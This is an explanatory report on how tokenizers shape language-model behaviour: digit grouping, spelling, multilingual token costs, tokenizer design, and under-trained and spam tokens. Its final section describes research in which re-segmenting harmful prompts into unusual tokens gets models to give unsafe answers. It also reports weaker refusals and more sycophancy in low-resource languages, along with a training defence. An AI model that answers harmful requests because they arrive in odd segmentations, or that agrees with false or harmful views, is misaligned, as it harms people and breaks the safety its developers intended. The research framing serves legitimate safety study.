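| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 9, 1, 3, 4 |

When digits are grouped from the right, each token lines up with the token of the same place value in the other number. To add 12,345 and 6,789, the model adds 345 and 789 to get 1134, keeps 134 and carries 1, then adds 12 + 6 + 1 to get 19.

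When digits are grouped in threes from the left, the tokens in 12345 + 6789 = 19134 don't line up, because the inputs become "123", "45" and "678", "9". To produce "191", the model has to add 123 to the 67 in "678", then add the carry from 45 + 89. It therefore has to split "678" into 67 and 8, although it receives the three digits as one token. A carry can also shift the groups in the answer. In 678901 + 456789 = 1135690, the inputs line up, but the answer becomes "113", "569", "0".

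When each digit is its own token, every token stands for one decimal place, and the model has only 100 pairs to learn to add, compared with a million pairs of three-digit groups. But numbers take up to three times as many tokens. Whatever the grouping, the model writes the leading digits first, so unless it works out the sum beforehand, it has to anticipate carries from digits it has not yet written.

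*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested the effect of digit grouping on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by adding commas to numbers, which forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right. Meister summarises the effect as a difference in accuracy of about 20%. The gap was smaller for the more capable models, and a model could recover much of the loss by first rewriting the numbers with commas.

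Later results are mixed. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues changed how already trained models grouped digits, and reported that grouping from the right improved results on sums with large numbers by 33%. In Meister's experiment, the models used their grouping from the start of training. Those that grouped from the right scored higher on GSM8K, with 23.4% against 19.8% in one pair of models and 22.4% against 20.8% in another.

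Meister's gains may be noise. Two of the unigram tokenizers split numbers identically and share all but 11 of their 128,256 entries, yet their models scored 18.7% and 17.5%. The tokenizer modelled on Claude's also groups digits from the left, and its model scored 22.7%, about as well as those that group from the right. GSM8K is also a weak test of digit grouping, because a number of up to three digits is a single token whichever direction the tokenizer groups from.

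### Letters inside tokens

A model with OpenAI's cl100k_base vocabulary receives the word "Hello" as the single number 9906. The input doesn't show that the word has five letters or that two of them are l's, which makes it hard for the model to count them. The best-known example of the resulting errors is the "strawberry problem", in which otherwise capable models miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

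A model can still learn how its tokens are spelled, because training text includes dictionaries, rhymes, words written out letter by letter, and typing errors that break a word into smaller tokens. It learns the spellings of common words more easily than those of rare ones. But to answer a letter-counting question immediately, it must recall the spelling and count the letters in a single step.

A reasoning model can spell out a word before counting its letters. Writing "H, e, l, l, o" puts each letter in its own token. OpenAI showed the benefit of working letter by letter in September 2024, when it introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In one example, o1-preview worked out that a coded message read "There are three R's in strawberry", while GPT-4o failed to decode it. Both models use the o200k_base tokenizer, so the improvement came from training and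 not from the tokenizer.

A company's chosen example doesn't show how often the method succeeds. But GPT-6 Astra still has the same merges as GPT-4o, and letters are just as hidden in its input. Any progress OpenAI's 2026 models have made on spelling must therefore come from better knowledge of how tokens are spelled, from reasoning, or from running a short program to count letters.

Spelling out a word before answering takes several tokens, while an immediate answer takes one, which matters if a program has to check thousands of strings. Reasoning also can't help if the model never learned how a rare token is spelled. Zheng and colleagues removed the need to recall spellings by giving trained models text already split into single characters, which improved results on string manipulation and code understanding by up to 14%. Models converted to read bytes also get better at spelling.

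A model that does poorly on letter-level tasks doesn't necessarily do poorly on others. Lopardo and colleagues compared the TokSuite models' scores on spelling and other letter-level tasks with their general performance and found mostly weak correlations. The one strong correlation was for Farsi and came from a single test of 40 items.

### Prompts that end in the middle of a word

The toy vocabulary from the explanation of byte-pair encoding shows how an unfinished word can lead to a wrong completion. Suppose a user types "newes" and wants the model to add the final "t". The tokenizer splits "newes" into "new" and "es", but in the training data it always merges "es" and "t" into "est". In a larger corpus, "es" would remain a separate token in words such as "yes", and the model would learn that "t" never follows it. The better the model has learned the training data, the less likely it is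 to complete "newest" correctly.

A common remedy, token healing, deletes the last token of the prompt and requires the next one to begin with the deleted text. Here it would delete "es" and allow "est·", where the dot marks the end of the word. But BPE always merges "new" and "est·" into "newest·", so those two tokens never appear in a row in the training data either. The program has to go back two tokens before it can choose "newest·". *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* describes a more exact solution that considers every token sequence consistent with the bytes typed so far.

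This problem is common in code editors, which request completions while the programmer is still typing a name. A trailing space can also cause it, since a prompt that ends in "Hello " separates the space from the word it normally shares a token with. Chat assistants mostly avoid the problem because a special token ends the user's message before the reply begins.

Repairing the tokens at the end of a prompt does little for errors elsewhere in it. Altıntaş and colleagues tried both token healing and byte-level probabilities on their altered questions and saw only limited improvement.

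The vocabulary also affects the probability a model assigns to a complete word. Lesci, Meister and colleagues measured this effect in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) without training a second model for each word. In the toy corpus, the eighth merge creates "newest·", which occurs six times, and the ninth would create "low·", which occurs five times. Stopping after eight merges gives "newest·" its own token and leaves "low·" in two pieces, although the two words are almost equally common.

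A real vocabulary has many such strings just on either side of its cutoff. If the probabilities a model assigns to these strings jump at the cutoff, the most likely cause is that only the strings on one side have their own tokens. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, to compare people just above and just below the threshold for a benefit. Lesci and colleagues found that having its own token made a string up to 17 times as probable in a small model. They also found an effect in the larger models they tested.

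### Do scale and reasoning make the tokenizer irrelevant?

The best argument that models can overcome their tokenizers' limits is OpenAI's record. The company kept the same merges from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra while its models improved enormously, so a vocabulary from 2024 has not prevented progress. Reasoning lets a model work around tokens that hide individual letters or group digits awkwardly, and the zero score on MBPP with Mistral NeMo's tokenizer did not carry over to Mistral's full-size models. But OpenAI's record can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have been better with a new vocabulary, since OpenAI has not released a version with one.

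In controlled experiments, the tokenizer's effects shrink as models grow but don't disappear. In the translation test, the gap between tokenizers halved between 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, but the same tokenizers ranked best and worst. Robustness to altered text improved only slightly as models grew to 7 billion parameters. In the SuperBPE comparison, at 8 billion parameters, scores rose by four points, though mostly on multiple-choice tests. The leading models are far larger, so extrapolating to them is risky. In Meister's experiments, increasing the size from 0.6 to 1.27 billion parameters reversed the order of about one pair of tokenizers in eight, as measured by bits per byte.

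Reasoning cannot recover some of the information a tokenizer discards. If a tokenizer replaces a curly brace with an "unknown" token or turns a decorative letter into a plain one, the model never receives the original character. When the tokenizer preserves the information, reasoning often lets the model do tasks it otherwise couldn't, such as spelling a word or lining up the digits in a sum, but the model uses extra tokens to do so.

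The tokenizer probably has little effect on what the best models can do in English tasks that leave room to reason. This conclusion is weaker for other languages, where the experiments found larger and more consistent differences. Those experiments tested tasks mainly in languages with plenty of text on the web, such as German, Chinese and Turkish. None tested tasks in Odia or Santali, which have some of the highest token premiums.

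## Can a tokenizer be made to serve smaller languages before training?

A developer can easily change a tokenizer before training starts. Adding a language's text to the tokenizer corpus reliably helps that language. Giving the language far more than its natural share of the corpus further reduces the number of tokens its text needs, but in the largest experiment so far it also made the model worse at predicting the language.

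### Fifty-four tokenizers and 31 languages

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers. In the main comparison, every model has 1.27 billion parameters and was trained on 9.2 billion tokens from the same mixture. The tokenizers have about 128,000 entries each. English makes up 37% of the mixture, 30 other languages make up 33%, and mathematics and code make up the rest. Russian alone accounts for 18%. Tamil has 17 MB out of 25 GB, which is about six million characters, or roughly a dozen novels.

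The researchers measured bits per byte on translated sentences, separately for each language. In all 31 languages, changing the tokenizer affected the result more than changing the random seed did. The best tokenizer also varied by language, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers came first for at least one. Averaging over languages hides these differences because gains in some languages cancel losses in others.

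Languages with less training text were more sensitive to the choice. The rank correlation between a language's share of the training text and the spread of its results was −0.52, where −1 would mean that a smaller share always came with a larger spread. Chinese is the main exception, with the sixth-largest share and the largest spread. The cause is uncertain because many of the languages with less text also use non-Latin scripts. Taken alone, script explains 17% of the variation in spread, and share of training text explains 8%.

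To test language coverage, Meister and colleagues trained tokenizers on English only, the six largest languages, the 21 largest and all 31. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer corpus raised the model's error on that language in every case, by 0.264 bits per byte for Chinese, 0.088 for Korean and less for the others. Some of this increase comes from the fixed token budget, because the model typically trained on 18% less text in an omitted language.

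Expanding coverage from six languages to 31 lowered the error for 30 of the 31 languages, while the change for English was smaller than the variation between random seeds.

### When a larger share does harm

Including more of a small language does not necessarily help it further. Meister and colleagues built five tokenizers that weighted the 30 non-English languages equally rather than by how much text they have. The average error on the 15 smallest languages rose with all five, by 0.003 to 0.018 bits per byte.

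They then reversed the shares, so that Tamil, which had the lowest weight in the model's training text, got the largest share of the tokenizer corpus. Tamil took 62% fewer tokens per word, which would lower its premium. But its error rose by 0.267 bits per byte, about three times the most it could have lost by being left out altogether.

The models had made two to three passes over their training mixture. When the researchers repeated the comparison with enough fresh text to train in a single pass, much of the damage disappeared.

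| Change in bits per byte with reversed shares | Repeated text | Single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

With repeated text, the languages with the least training data lost most. With a single pass, that pattern was gone.

Meister and colleagues suspect overfitting. A larger share of the vocabulary gives Tamil longer, more specific tokens that each occur in fewer contexts. If the model reads those few contexts several times, it may memorise them instead of learning how the token is used in general. Shorter tokens can be safer because the model sees them in more words. In the toy vocabulary from the explanation of BPE, a model that reads "lowest" as "low" and "est·" can reuse what it learned about "est·" from "widest", but it has to learn a single token for "lowest" from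 that token's own occurrences.

The experiments don't isolate this mechanism, and one check counts against its simplest version, because Tamil tokens that the model had hardly ever seen in training account for at most 14% of the rise. The rest is spread across the vocabulary, including strings that are tokens in both tokenizers and occurred about equally often in training. The smaller number of Tamil tokens isn't the main cause either, since most of the rise remained when the researchers matched the token counts. Overfitting may reasonably explain the half of the rise that vanished with fresh text, but the other half has no good explanation yet.

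Meister and colleagues recommend weighting languages by how much text they have, and testing any other weighting against that default. The tokenizer with the lowest average error was ordinary BPE with this default weighting and a pretokenization pattern that splits numbers into single digits and keeps apostrophes attached to words. It ranked no lower than 11th of 54 for any of the ten languages with the least text, so a developer doesn't have to pick which small language to favour.

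### Parity-aware BPE

Parity-aware BPE aims directly for equal token counts across languages. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes only the rule that selects the next merge. In ordinary BPE, that rule usually favours the languages with the most text.

1. It encodes a small set of parallel translations with the merges learned so far.
2. It finds the language that needs the most tokens for them.
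3. It takes the most frequent pair in that language's part of the corpus and adds it to the vocabulary.
4. It applies the merge to the text of every language and starts again.

Suppose the same 1,000 sentences currently take 30,000 tokens in English, 45,000 in Hindi and 60,000 in Tamil. The next merges all come from Tamil text until its token count falls below Hindi's. Merges then come from Hindi and Tamil in turn, and English gets another only when both counts have fallen to its level. After training, the tokenizer encodes text exactly as any other BPE tokenizer does.

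Once a language's tokens are as long as the pretokenization rule allows, further merges don't help it, but the algorithm would keep selecting it. One variant therefore limits how often a language can be selected within the previous 100 merges. A hybrid variant uses ordinary merges for the first half and applies the parity rule only in the second half.

Foroutan and colleagues compared ordinary BPE with the parity rule on 30 languages, using vocabularies of 128,000 entries. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when every language needs the same number of tokens. The parity rule lowered it from 0.064 to 0.007. By the usual definition of the coefficient, two languages picked at random differed by about 13% of the average token count with ordinary BPE and by about 1% with the parity rule. The average stayed at about 36 tokens per sentence. The ordinary tokenizer was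 already far more equal across languages than most released ones, because its corpus covered all 30 languages and gave the smaller ones extra weight.

The evidence on quality is mixed. Foroutan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tested them in 22 languages. The hybrid version scored higher than ordinary BPE in 14 languages and lower in six, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. Many scores were also close to chance, such as 25.0% for Bengali with ordinary BPE, where guessing would score 25%, so tests like these would not detect a moderate loss in quality.

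Meister and colleagues did find a loss when they used bits per byte, a more sensitive measure. The table shows how several changes to the tokenizer affected the average error over the 31 languages. Differences below about 0.003 could be due to the random seed.

| Change to the tokenizer | Change in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Corpus in English only | +0.039 |
| Unigram instead of BPE | +0.032 |
| Reversed language shares | +0.026 |
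| Six largest languages only | +0.020 |
| Parity-aware instead of ordinary BPE | +0.020 |
| Equal language weights | +0.011 |
| Splitting only at whitespace | +0.005 |

Parity-aware BPE raised the error half as much as building the tokenizer on English alone did. In a separate comparison, a hybrid version with the limit on repeated wins had an error 0.008 lower than the pure version. A developer can therefore undo some of the increase in error by accepting slightly less equal token counts.

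The two studies share two authors, and their results are easier to reconcile than they look. The 3-billion-parameter models trained on eleven times as many tokens, and their training mixture gave small languages extra weight. If long tokens hurt a language mainly when it has little text, parity should do less harm in that setting. No experiment has varied the amount of text while comparing the two kinds of BPE.

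The unigram result is less certain, because Meister and colleagues used an implementation known to perform worse than the original, and *MinGram* (Land, 2026) reports that unigram-family tokenizers consistently beat BPE in bits per byte.

### Replacing UTF-8 bytes

Parity-aware BPE still starts from bytes, so a Hindi letter begins as three tokens. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* proposes starting from an encoding called SCRIPT, in which every character begins as two tokens. One gives the character's script and type, such as "Devanagari letter", and the other gives its position within that group. There are 468 tokens for groups and 1,448 for positions, so the base vocabulary has 1,916 entries, compared with 256 for bytes.

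*BPE Stays on SCRIPT* compares the two encodings in tokenizers with 256,000 merges. The table gives tokens per character before any merges and after all of them.

| Language | Bytes, before merges | SCRIPT, before merges | Bytes, GPT-4o's pattern | SCRIPT, GPT-4o's pattern | Bytes, GPT-4's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.01 | 2.00 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Russian | 1.81 | 2.00 | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.231 |
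| Hindi | 2.51 | 2.00 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.506 |
| Punjabi | 2.54 | 2.00 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.605 |
| Thai | 2.68 | 2.00 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.426 |

With the same pretokenization pattern, the encoding makes no practical difference to these languages' premiums, because they have enough text for BPE to learn the merges that assemble their characters. The benefit should be larger for a language with almost no merges of its own. The Shan word for "you" has four characters and takes 9 tokens on GPT-4, but would take at most 8 with SCRIPT.

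Pretokenization matters much more. GPT-4's pattern cuts Hindi words at their vowel signs, and Hindi text takes 56% more tokens with it than with GPT-4o's pattern. The new pattern, rather than the new vocabulary entries, may therefore explain some of the fall in Hindi's premium between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Llama 3 inherited the old pattern, which limits what Meta could gain by adding Hindi tokens.

A related fix works with ordinary bytes. BPE sometimes merges a whole character with part of the next one, and GPT-4o's vocabulary has 874 such tokens. Requiring BPE to complete each character before merging it with anything else removes most of these tokens and makes the tokenized text very slightly shorter.

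The paper trained no language models. Meister and colleagues included three tokenizers with this encoding, but none of their controlled comparisons changes the encoding alone, so its effect on quality is unknown.

### A vocabulary for each language

All these methods divide one vocabulary among many languages. Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *To Each Language Its Tokenizer*, instead built a very large vocabulary from which a user can extract the part for one or more languages. They trained BPE on one language, continued on the next, and recorded the 24,000 entries each language needs, reusing existing tokens where possible. The full vocabulary for 21 languages has 387,000 entries.

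The next table shows how many tokens each tokenizer needs relative to one with 24,000 entries built for that language alone.

| Tokenizer | Entries | Croatian | Nepali | Sinhala | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 128,000 | 1.62 | 2.43 | 6.68 | 1.84 | 7.40 |
| Qwen3 | 152,000 | 1.66 | 4.15 | 5.38 | 1.84 | 6.33 |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary BPE on the 21 languages | 384,000 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
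| Extracted part | 24,000 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

Ordinary BPE does just as well if it has enough entries and the right corpus. But the modular version lets a model running in Telugu score only 24,000 tokens at each step instead of 387,000, which matters most for small models. The developer has to plan for this before pretraining, because the model must train with different parts of the vocabulary.

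Signe and colleagues report competitive results on multiple-choice questions, summarisation and translation. However, they built the tokenizers for languages such as Telugu and Sinhala only to measure token counts and speed. Their main set is 21 European languages with moderate or large amounts of text. Giving every language 24,000 entries regardless of how much training data it has resembles the equal weighting that raised errors in the 54-tokenizer study, so the method still needs to be tested on models for small languages.

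### Covering languages the first model will not learn

A tokenizer that lasts for several generations may have to serve languages that the developer adds later. In *One Tokenizer to Rule Them All*, Abagyan and colleagues (2025) trained a "universal" tokenizer on more languages than the first model's pretraining covered. They compared models using it with models whose tokenizers were built only for the pretraining languages, after training both further on new languages. The universal tokenizer raised win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answers, by up to 20.2%. For languages missing from both the tokenizer corpus and pretraining, the gain was up to 5%. Performance on most of the original languages hardly declined.

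Meister and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They built four tokenizers on a much wider pool of languages but trained the models on the usual 31. For 183 languages outside the training mixture, the average error was 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte higher than with the narrower tokenizers. The vocabulary's tokens for these languages were under-trained.

The results differ because Meister and colleagues tested the models before they had learned the new languages, while Abagyan and colleagues tested them afterwards. Unused entries are a drawback until someone trains them, and then they make the language easier to learn, with less compute. On the 31 original languages, the wider pool raised the average error by 0.006 to 0.009 in three of the four comparisons and lowered it by 0.008 in the other. That is a small drawback if the developer later adds the languages, and the wider pool may avoid the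 need to add tokens after training, which is harder. If the developer never adds the languages, the first model gets no benefit from the extra entries.

### Screening candidates before training

Training a model for every candidate tokenizer takes a lot of compute, so Meister and colleagues tried to predict how well models would perform from the tokenizers alone. They used nine measures, including bytes per token, tokens per word, how evenly the tokenizer uses its entries, and how often it splits a character. For each pair of tokenizers, they used the differences in these measures in a simple statistical model to predict which tokenizer would give the lower average error. To keep the test fair, they held out each group of closely related tokenizers in turn.

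| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common order | 57% |
| Nine measures, one value per tokenizer | 74% |
| Nine measures, separate values for 31 languages | 89% |
| Training smaller models, 0.2 to 0.6 billion parameters | 83–88% |

Most of the improvement comes from measuring each language separately. The figures for smaller models come from only 17 tokenizers, so the test doesn't establish that screening is better than training small models, though screening does take less compute.

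This looks more hopeful than the earlier failures to predict a model's quality from its tokenizer, but the prediction is only of bits per byte, which had no measurable link to these models' scores on TokSuite's questions. It was also fitted to results from models that share an architecture and a training mixture. A developer working with different languages would have to train some models first to fit a new prediction, or trust that the old one still applies.

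An accuracy of 89% is good enough to discard weak candidates, but not to choose the best one. Ten remaining candidates form 45 pairs, and about five of those would be ranked in the wrong order, probably more if the candidates are similar. A sensible procedure is to screen many tokenizers with little compute, then train small models with the few that remain. Something like this already happens. The release notes in *Tokenizer ablations* list 21 models from the development of Apertus, an open Swiss model family, and the released tokenizers include more than 20 parity-aware versions.

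For a vocabulary that will last for years, the bigger risk is screening it against the wrong languages. Among the 54 tokenizers, those that packed more text into each token tended to have lower error on the 31 trained languages, but higher error on average over all 214 languages in the test set. Screening only on the first model's languages can therefore favor a tokenizer that works poorly for languages added later. The developer should include every language the vocabulary may have to serve, and check token counts as well as predicted error, since users will pay for those tokens in every later model.

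### From one billion parameters to the frontier

A text's token count depends only on the tokenizer, so it stays the same in a larger model that uses the same tokenizer. The benefit of including a language in the tokenizer's training corpus very likely carries over to larger models too, at least in cost and context length.

The harm from giving a small language too much vocabulary is much less certain at scale. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,600 times as many as each model in the 54-tokenizer study. A frontier model's training data contains far more Tamil than a dozen novels, and half of Tamil's loss disappeared once the training text no longer repeated. A vocabulary of 200,000 entries also has more room for every language than one of 128,000. The Tamil result therefore doesn't give developers of large models a reason to keep the language's premium high.

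The warning may still apply to languages such as Santali, which have so little text that even a frontier developer has to repeat it during training. For these languages, the vocabulary with the lowest premium may not be the one that gives the best predictions. Meister and colleagues checked their rankings with twice the training budget and found little change in the averages, but they used only 11 models, none larger than 1.27 billion parameters.

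## Does the tokenizer affect how well safety training works?

Researchers have found in direct tests that models refuse harmful requests less reliably when the same text is split into unusual tokens. It is far less certain that tokenizers explain why models are less safe in some languages than in others, because the languages whose text is split into the most tokens also tend to have the least training data.

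Safety training is the part of post-training in which developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. Most of the training examples are in English or other languages with plenty of data, and nearly all reach the model in their canonical segmentation. The hypothesis is that refusals generalise less well to text that the tokenizer splits in unfamiliar ways or into very small pieces. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* that if a tokenizer breaks a language into many small pieces, the model connects those pieces only loosely to the ideas that should trigger a refusal.

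Fragmented text isn't necessarily unfamiliar to a model. A model has almost never seen non-canonical segmentations in training, but in a heavily fragmented language the small pieces are the canonical segmentation, so the model has seen them in all its text in that language. Ghosh and Jyothi note that Qwen3's tokenizer cuts nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, almost down to single characters. Experiments on re-segmented English therefore don't show how well safety training works in Tamil.

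### Reading a request and refusing it

Instruction-tuned models handle English text surprisingly well even when it is split into tokens differently from how their tokenizer would normally split it. Zheng and colleagues tested three of these models on 20 benchmarks, using randomly chosen segmentations of the text. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73%. Even when every character was a separate token, they kept 91%, 79% and 62%, respectively.

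Losses are larger in other languages. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi found average losses of about 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B, with larger losses in languages that the tokenizer already splits finely. The losses mostly remained when the new segmentation had almost the same number of tokens as the canonical one, so longer input can't be the main cause.

The ability to answer such prompts comes from instruction tuning. Zheng and colleagues found that a base model could recognise re-segmented words and repeat over 90% of them correctly. But it could not tell an unusual segmentation from a spelling mistake, and it continued the text with garbled words. Instruction tuning teaches a model to write a clean answer even when the question looks messy. This skill applies to every request the model can read, while refusals depend on a narrower set of examples,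 so a model can learn to answer text that its safety training did not prepare it for.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, tested OLMo 2 7B on harmful prompts. The model gave no unsafe answers with canonical segmentation, but 22.8% of attempts with random segmentations of the same prompts produced an unsafe answer.

They also trained two simple classifiers on the model's internal activations. One, which separates harmful from harmless prompts, recognised every harmful prompt in canonical form but only 60% after random re-segmentation. The other, which identifies the topic of a harmful prompt, fell from 76% to 57% accuracy. Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%. The model therefore also lost some of the prompts' meaning, so the missing refusals are not purely a failure of safety training.

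A defence that Wolf and colleagues developed shows more clearly that a model can get better at reading unfamiliar segmentations while getting hardly any better at refusing harmful prompts segmented that way. They trained the model to respond to re-segmented prompts as it does to canonical ones. When the training included harmful prompts, the success rate of segmentations chosen to prevent refusals fell from 40% to 2%. When it included only harmless prompts, the rate fell to just 31.5%, even though the training had removed about three quarters of the difference between the model's internal representations of re-segmented and canonical harmful prompts.

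The full training also made refusals more robust to spelling errors, which change the tokens in ordinary use. It worked on small Llama and Gemma models too, though it lowered benchmark accuracy somewhat.

The 22.8% figure may overstate the problem for other models, because OLMo 2 was the worst of the three models Zheng and colleagues tested at handling text split in unusual ways. Users of an ordinary chat service also can't choose how the provider's tokenizer splits their text.

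### Under-trained tokens

Canonical text can also contain unfamiliar tokens, if a string was common in the tokenizer corpus but rare in the model's training text. Sometimes a single document in the tokenizer corpus is enough to create such an under-trained token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched the published tokenizer corpus of StarCoder2, a programming model, and traced several long, useless tokens to one file that repeats placeholder text to show how long Java variable names can be.

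Land and Bartolo find such tokens from the model's weights, without the training text. If the embedding and output matrices are separate, a token's embedding row changes only when the token occurs in the input, apart from any weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training. The row of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting values, so a row with unusually small values suggests that the token may not have occurred in training.

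The output matrix gives another. At every training step, the model lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct next token. Tokens that are never correct only get pushed down, so their rows all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of some tokens they know to be unused, which gives a vector u, and compare each token's row wₜ with it:

distance(t) = 1 − (wₜ · u) / (|wₜ| |u|)

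A distance near zero means the row points in nearly the same direction as the unused rows. The researchers then prompt the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. They count a token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. For one version of OLMo, they could check the warning signs against actual token counts, and the two matched closely. Checking the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 from the shortlist.

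The results for reused vocabularies show how a tokenizer can get worse when another model inherits it. Each model in the table has a shortlist of about 1,000 tokens.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX-20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

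EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia on the same dataset used to train their tokenizer, while the Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo on different text. The best-known under-trained token, the username "SolidGoldMagikarp", was confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

Larger inherited vocabularies had more of these tokens. Llama 3 8B had 556 and Qwen1.5 72B had 2,047, and both use vocabularies built on OpenAI's cl100k_base. Inheritance isn't the only cause, since Gemma 2B had 3,161 and Gemma 7B had 800, and both use Google's own vocabulary.

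Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens could weaken a model's safeguards as well as garble its output. But their test measures whether a model can repeat a token, and a model that can't may still refuse a harmful request that contains it.

### The spam phrases in o200k_base

OpenAI's o200k_base vocabulary has a large group of such problem tokens in Chinese. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six experts label the vocabulary's more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters. The experts classed 773 of them (46.6%) as polluted. Of these, 459 refer to online gambling and 219 to pornography, and most of the rest come from video and game sites. The older cl100k_base has no such tokens.

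The researchers asked several OpenAI models to repeat and explain these phrases, and compared the results with those for ordinary Chinese tokens.

| Model | Repeats ordinary tokens | Repeats spam tokens | Explains ordinary tokens | Explains spam tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 54% | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97% | 60% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
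| o4-mini | 93% | 37% | 91% | 40% |

GPT-4 Turbo, whose older vocabulary splits these phrases into several ordinary tokens, repeats them perfectly. The newer models fail because they receive each phrase as a single token that they handle badly.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the phrases occur in pretraining text, in blocks of spam at the top and bottom of web pages, but not in post-training data. That would explain why models often answer one spam phrase with another, since they could hardly have learned such associations from tokens they had never seen. If so, the tokens fit the hypothesis about safety training well, because the model has learned them in pretraining but has never practised responding to them. But a repetition test doesn't measure whether the model would still refuse a harmful request.

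They also estimate, from one entry's position in the vocabulary, that pages related to it made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. This estimate is speculative because the position reflects only the text used to train the tokenizer, which may have contained more spam than the text used to train the model.

GPT-6 Astra still has GPT-4o's merges, so it almost certainly has the spam tokens too. The tests only cover models up to 2025, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra handles these tokens better. A new base model's embeddings all start from random values, so it learns to use inherited spam tokens only if they appear in its training text. Cleaning that text more thoroughly could therefore leave the tokens less trained.

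The waste is small, at about 0.4% of the vocabulary, but it can affect harmless questions because some of the entries are everyday phrases such as "free video" and "watch online".

### Refusals and harmful answers by language

Speakers of some languages get weaker protection, but the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the model. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of where refusals fail, tested ten models on 296 harmful requests, each with a link to a web page that would help. The model first decided whether to fetch the page and, if it did, how to answer. The low-resource languages in the table are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The last three columns count only requests for which the model fetched the page.

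| Models | Fetched, English | Fetched, Chinese and Hindi | Fetched, low-resource | Harmful answer, English | Harmful answer, Chinese and Hindi | Harmful answer, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open, 3–14 billion parameters | 62% | 76% | 92% | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Two open, 27–31 billion | 33% | 41% | 40% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Four closed | 39% | 44% | 71% | 47% | 67% | 61% |

On average, the ten models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. A general increase in fetching doesn't explain the difference. The four closed models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo.

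The small models gave fewer harmful answers outside English, but this doesn't show that they were safer. Nawal and colleagues required four of these models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, then audited the harmless answers. Only 40% were real refusals, while 51.5% were either excuses about language difficulties or unusable answers.

Other measurements give mixed results on whether models are less safe in languages other than English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages. The sample is small, and a model labelled the answers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which covers 1.9 million responses in ten languages, reports that 22 of 61 configurations of closed models were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.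 In *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asia, refusals were unusually common in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu, and an old Mistral model refused 61.6% of the Punjabi prompts.

Shah and colleagues measured how often models agree with users' opinions, including false and harmful ones. They tested six open models in 38 languages by comparing the average log-probability per token of two fixed replies, one agreeing and one not. The agreeing reply scored higher 11 to 36 percentage points more often in languages almost absent from instruction tuning, such as Khmer and Lao, than in well-covered ones. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on harmless ones.

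Some of that rise may come from models being confused. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart might pick each about half the time, and average rates in the least-covered languages ranged from 35% to 57%. But confusion alone is a poor explanation for the worst cases, where several models agreed with harmful prompts more than 70% of the time.

### Does fragmentation explain the gaps?

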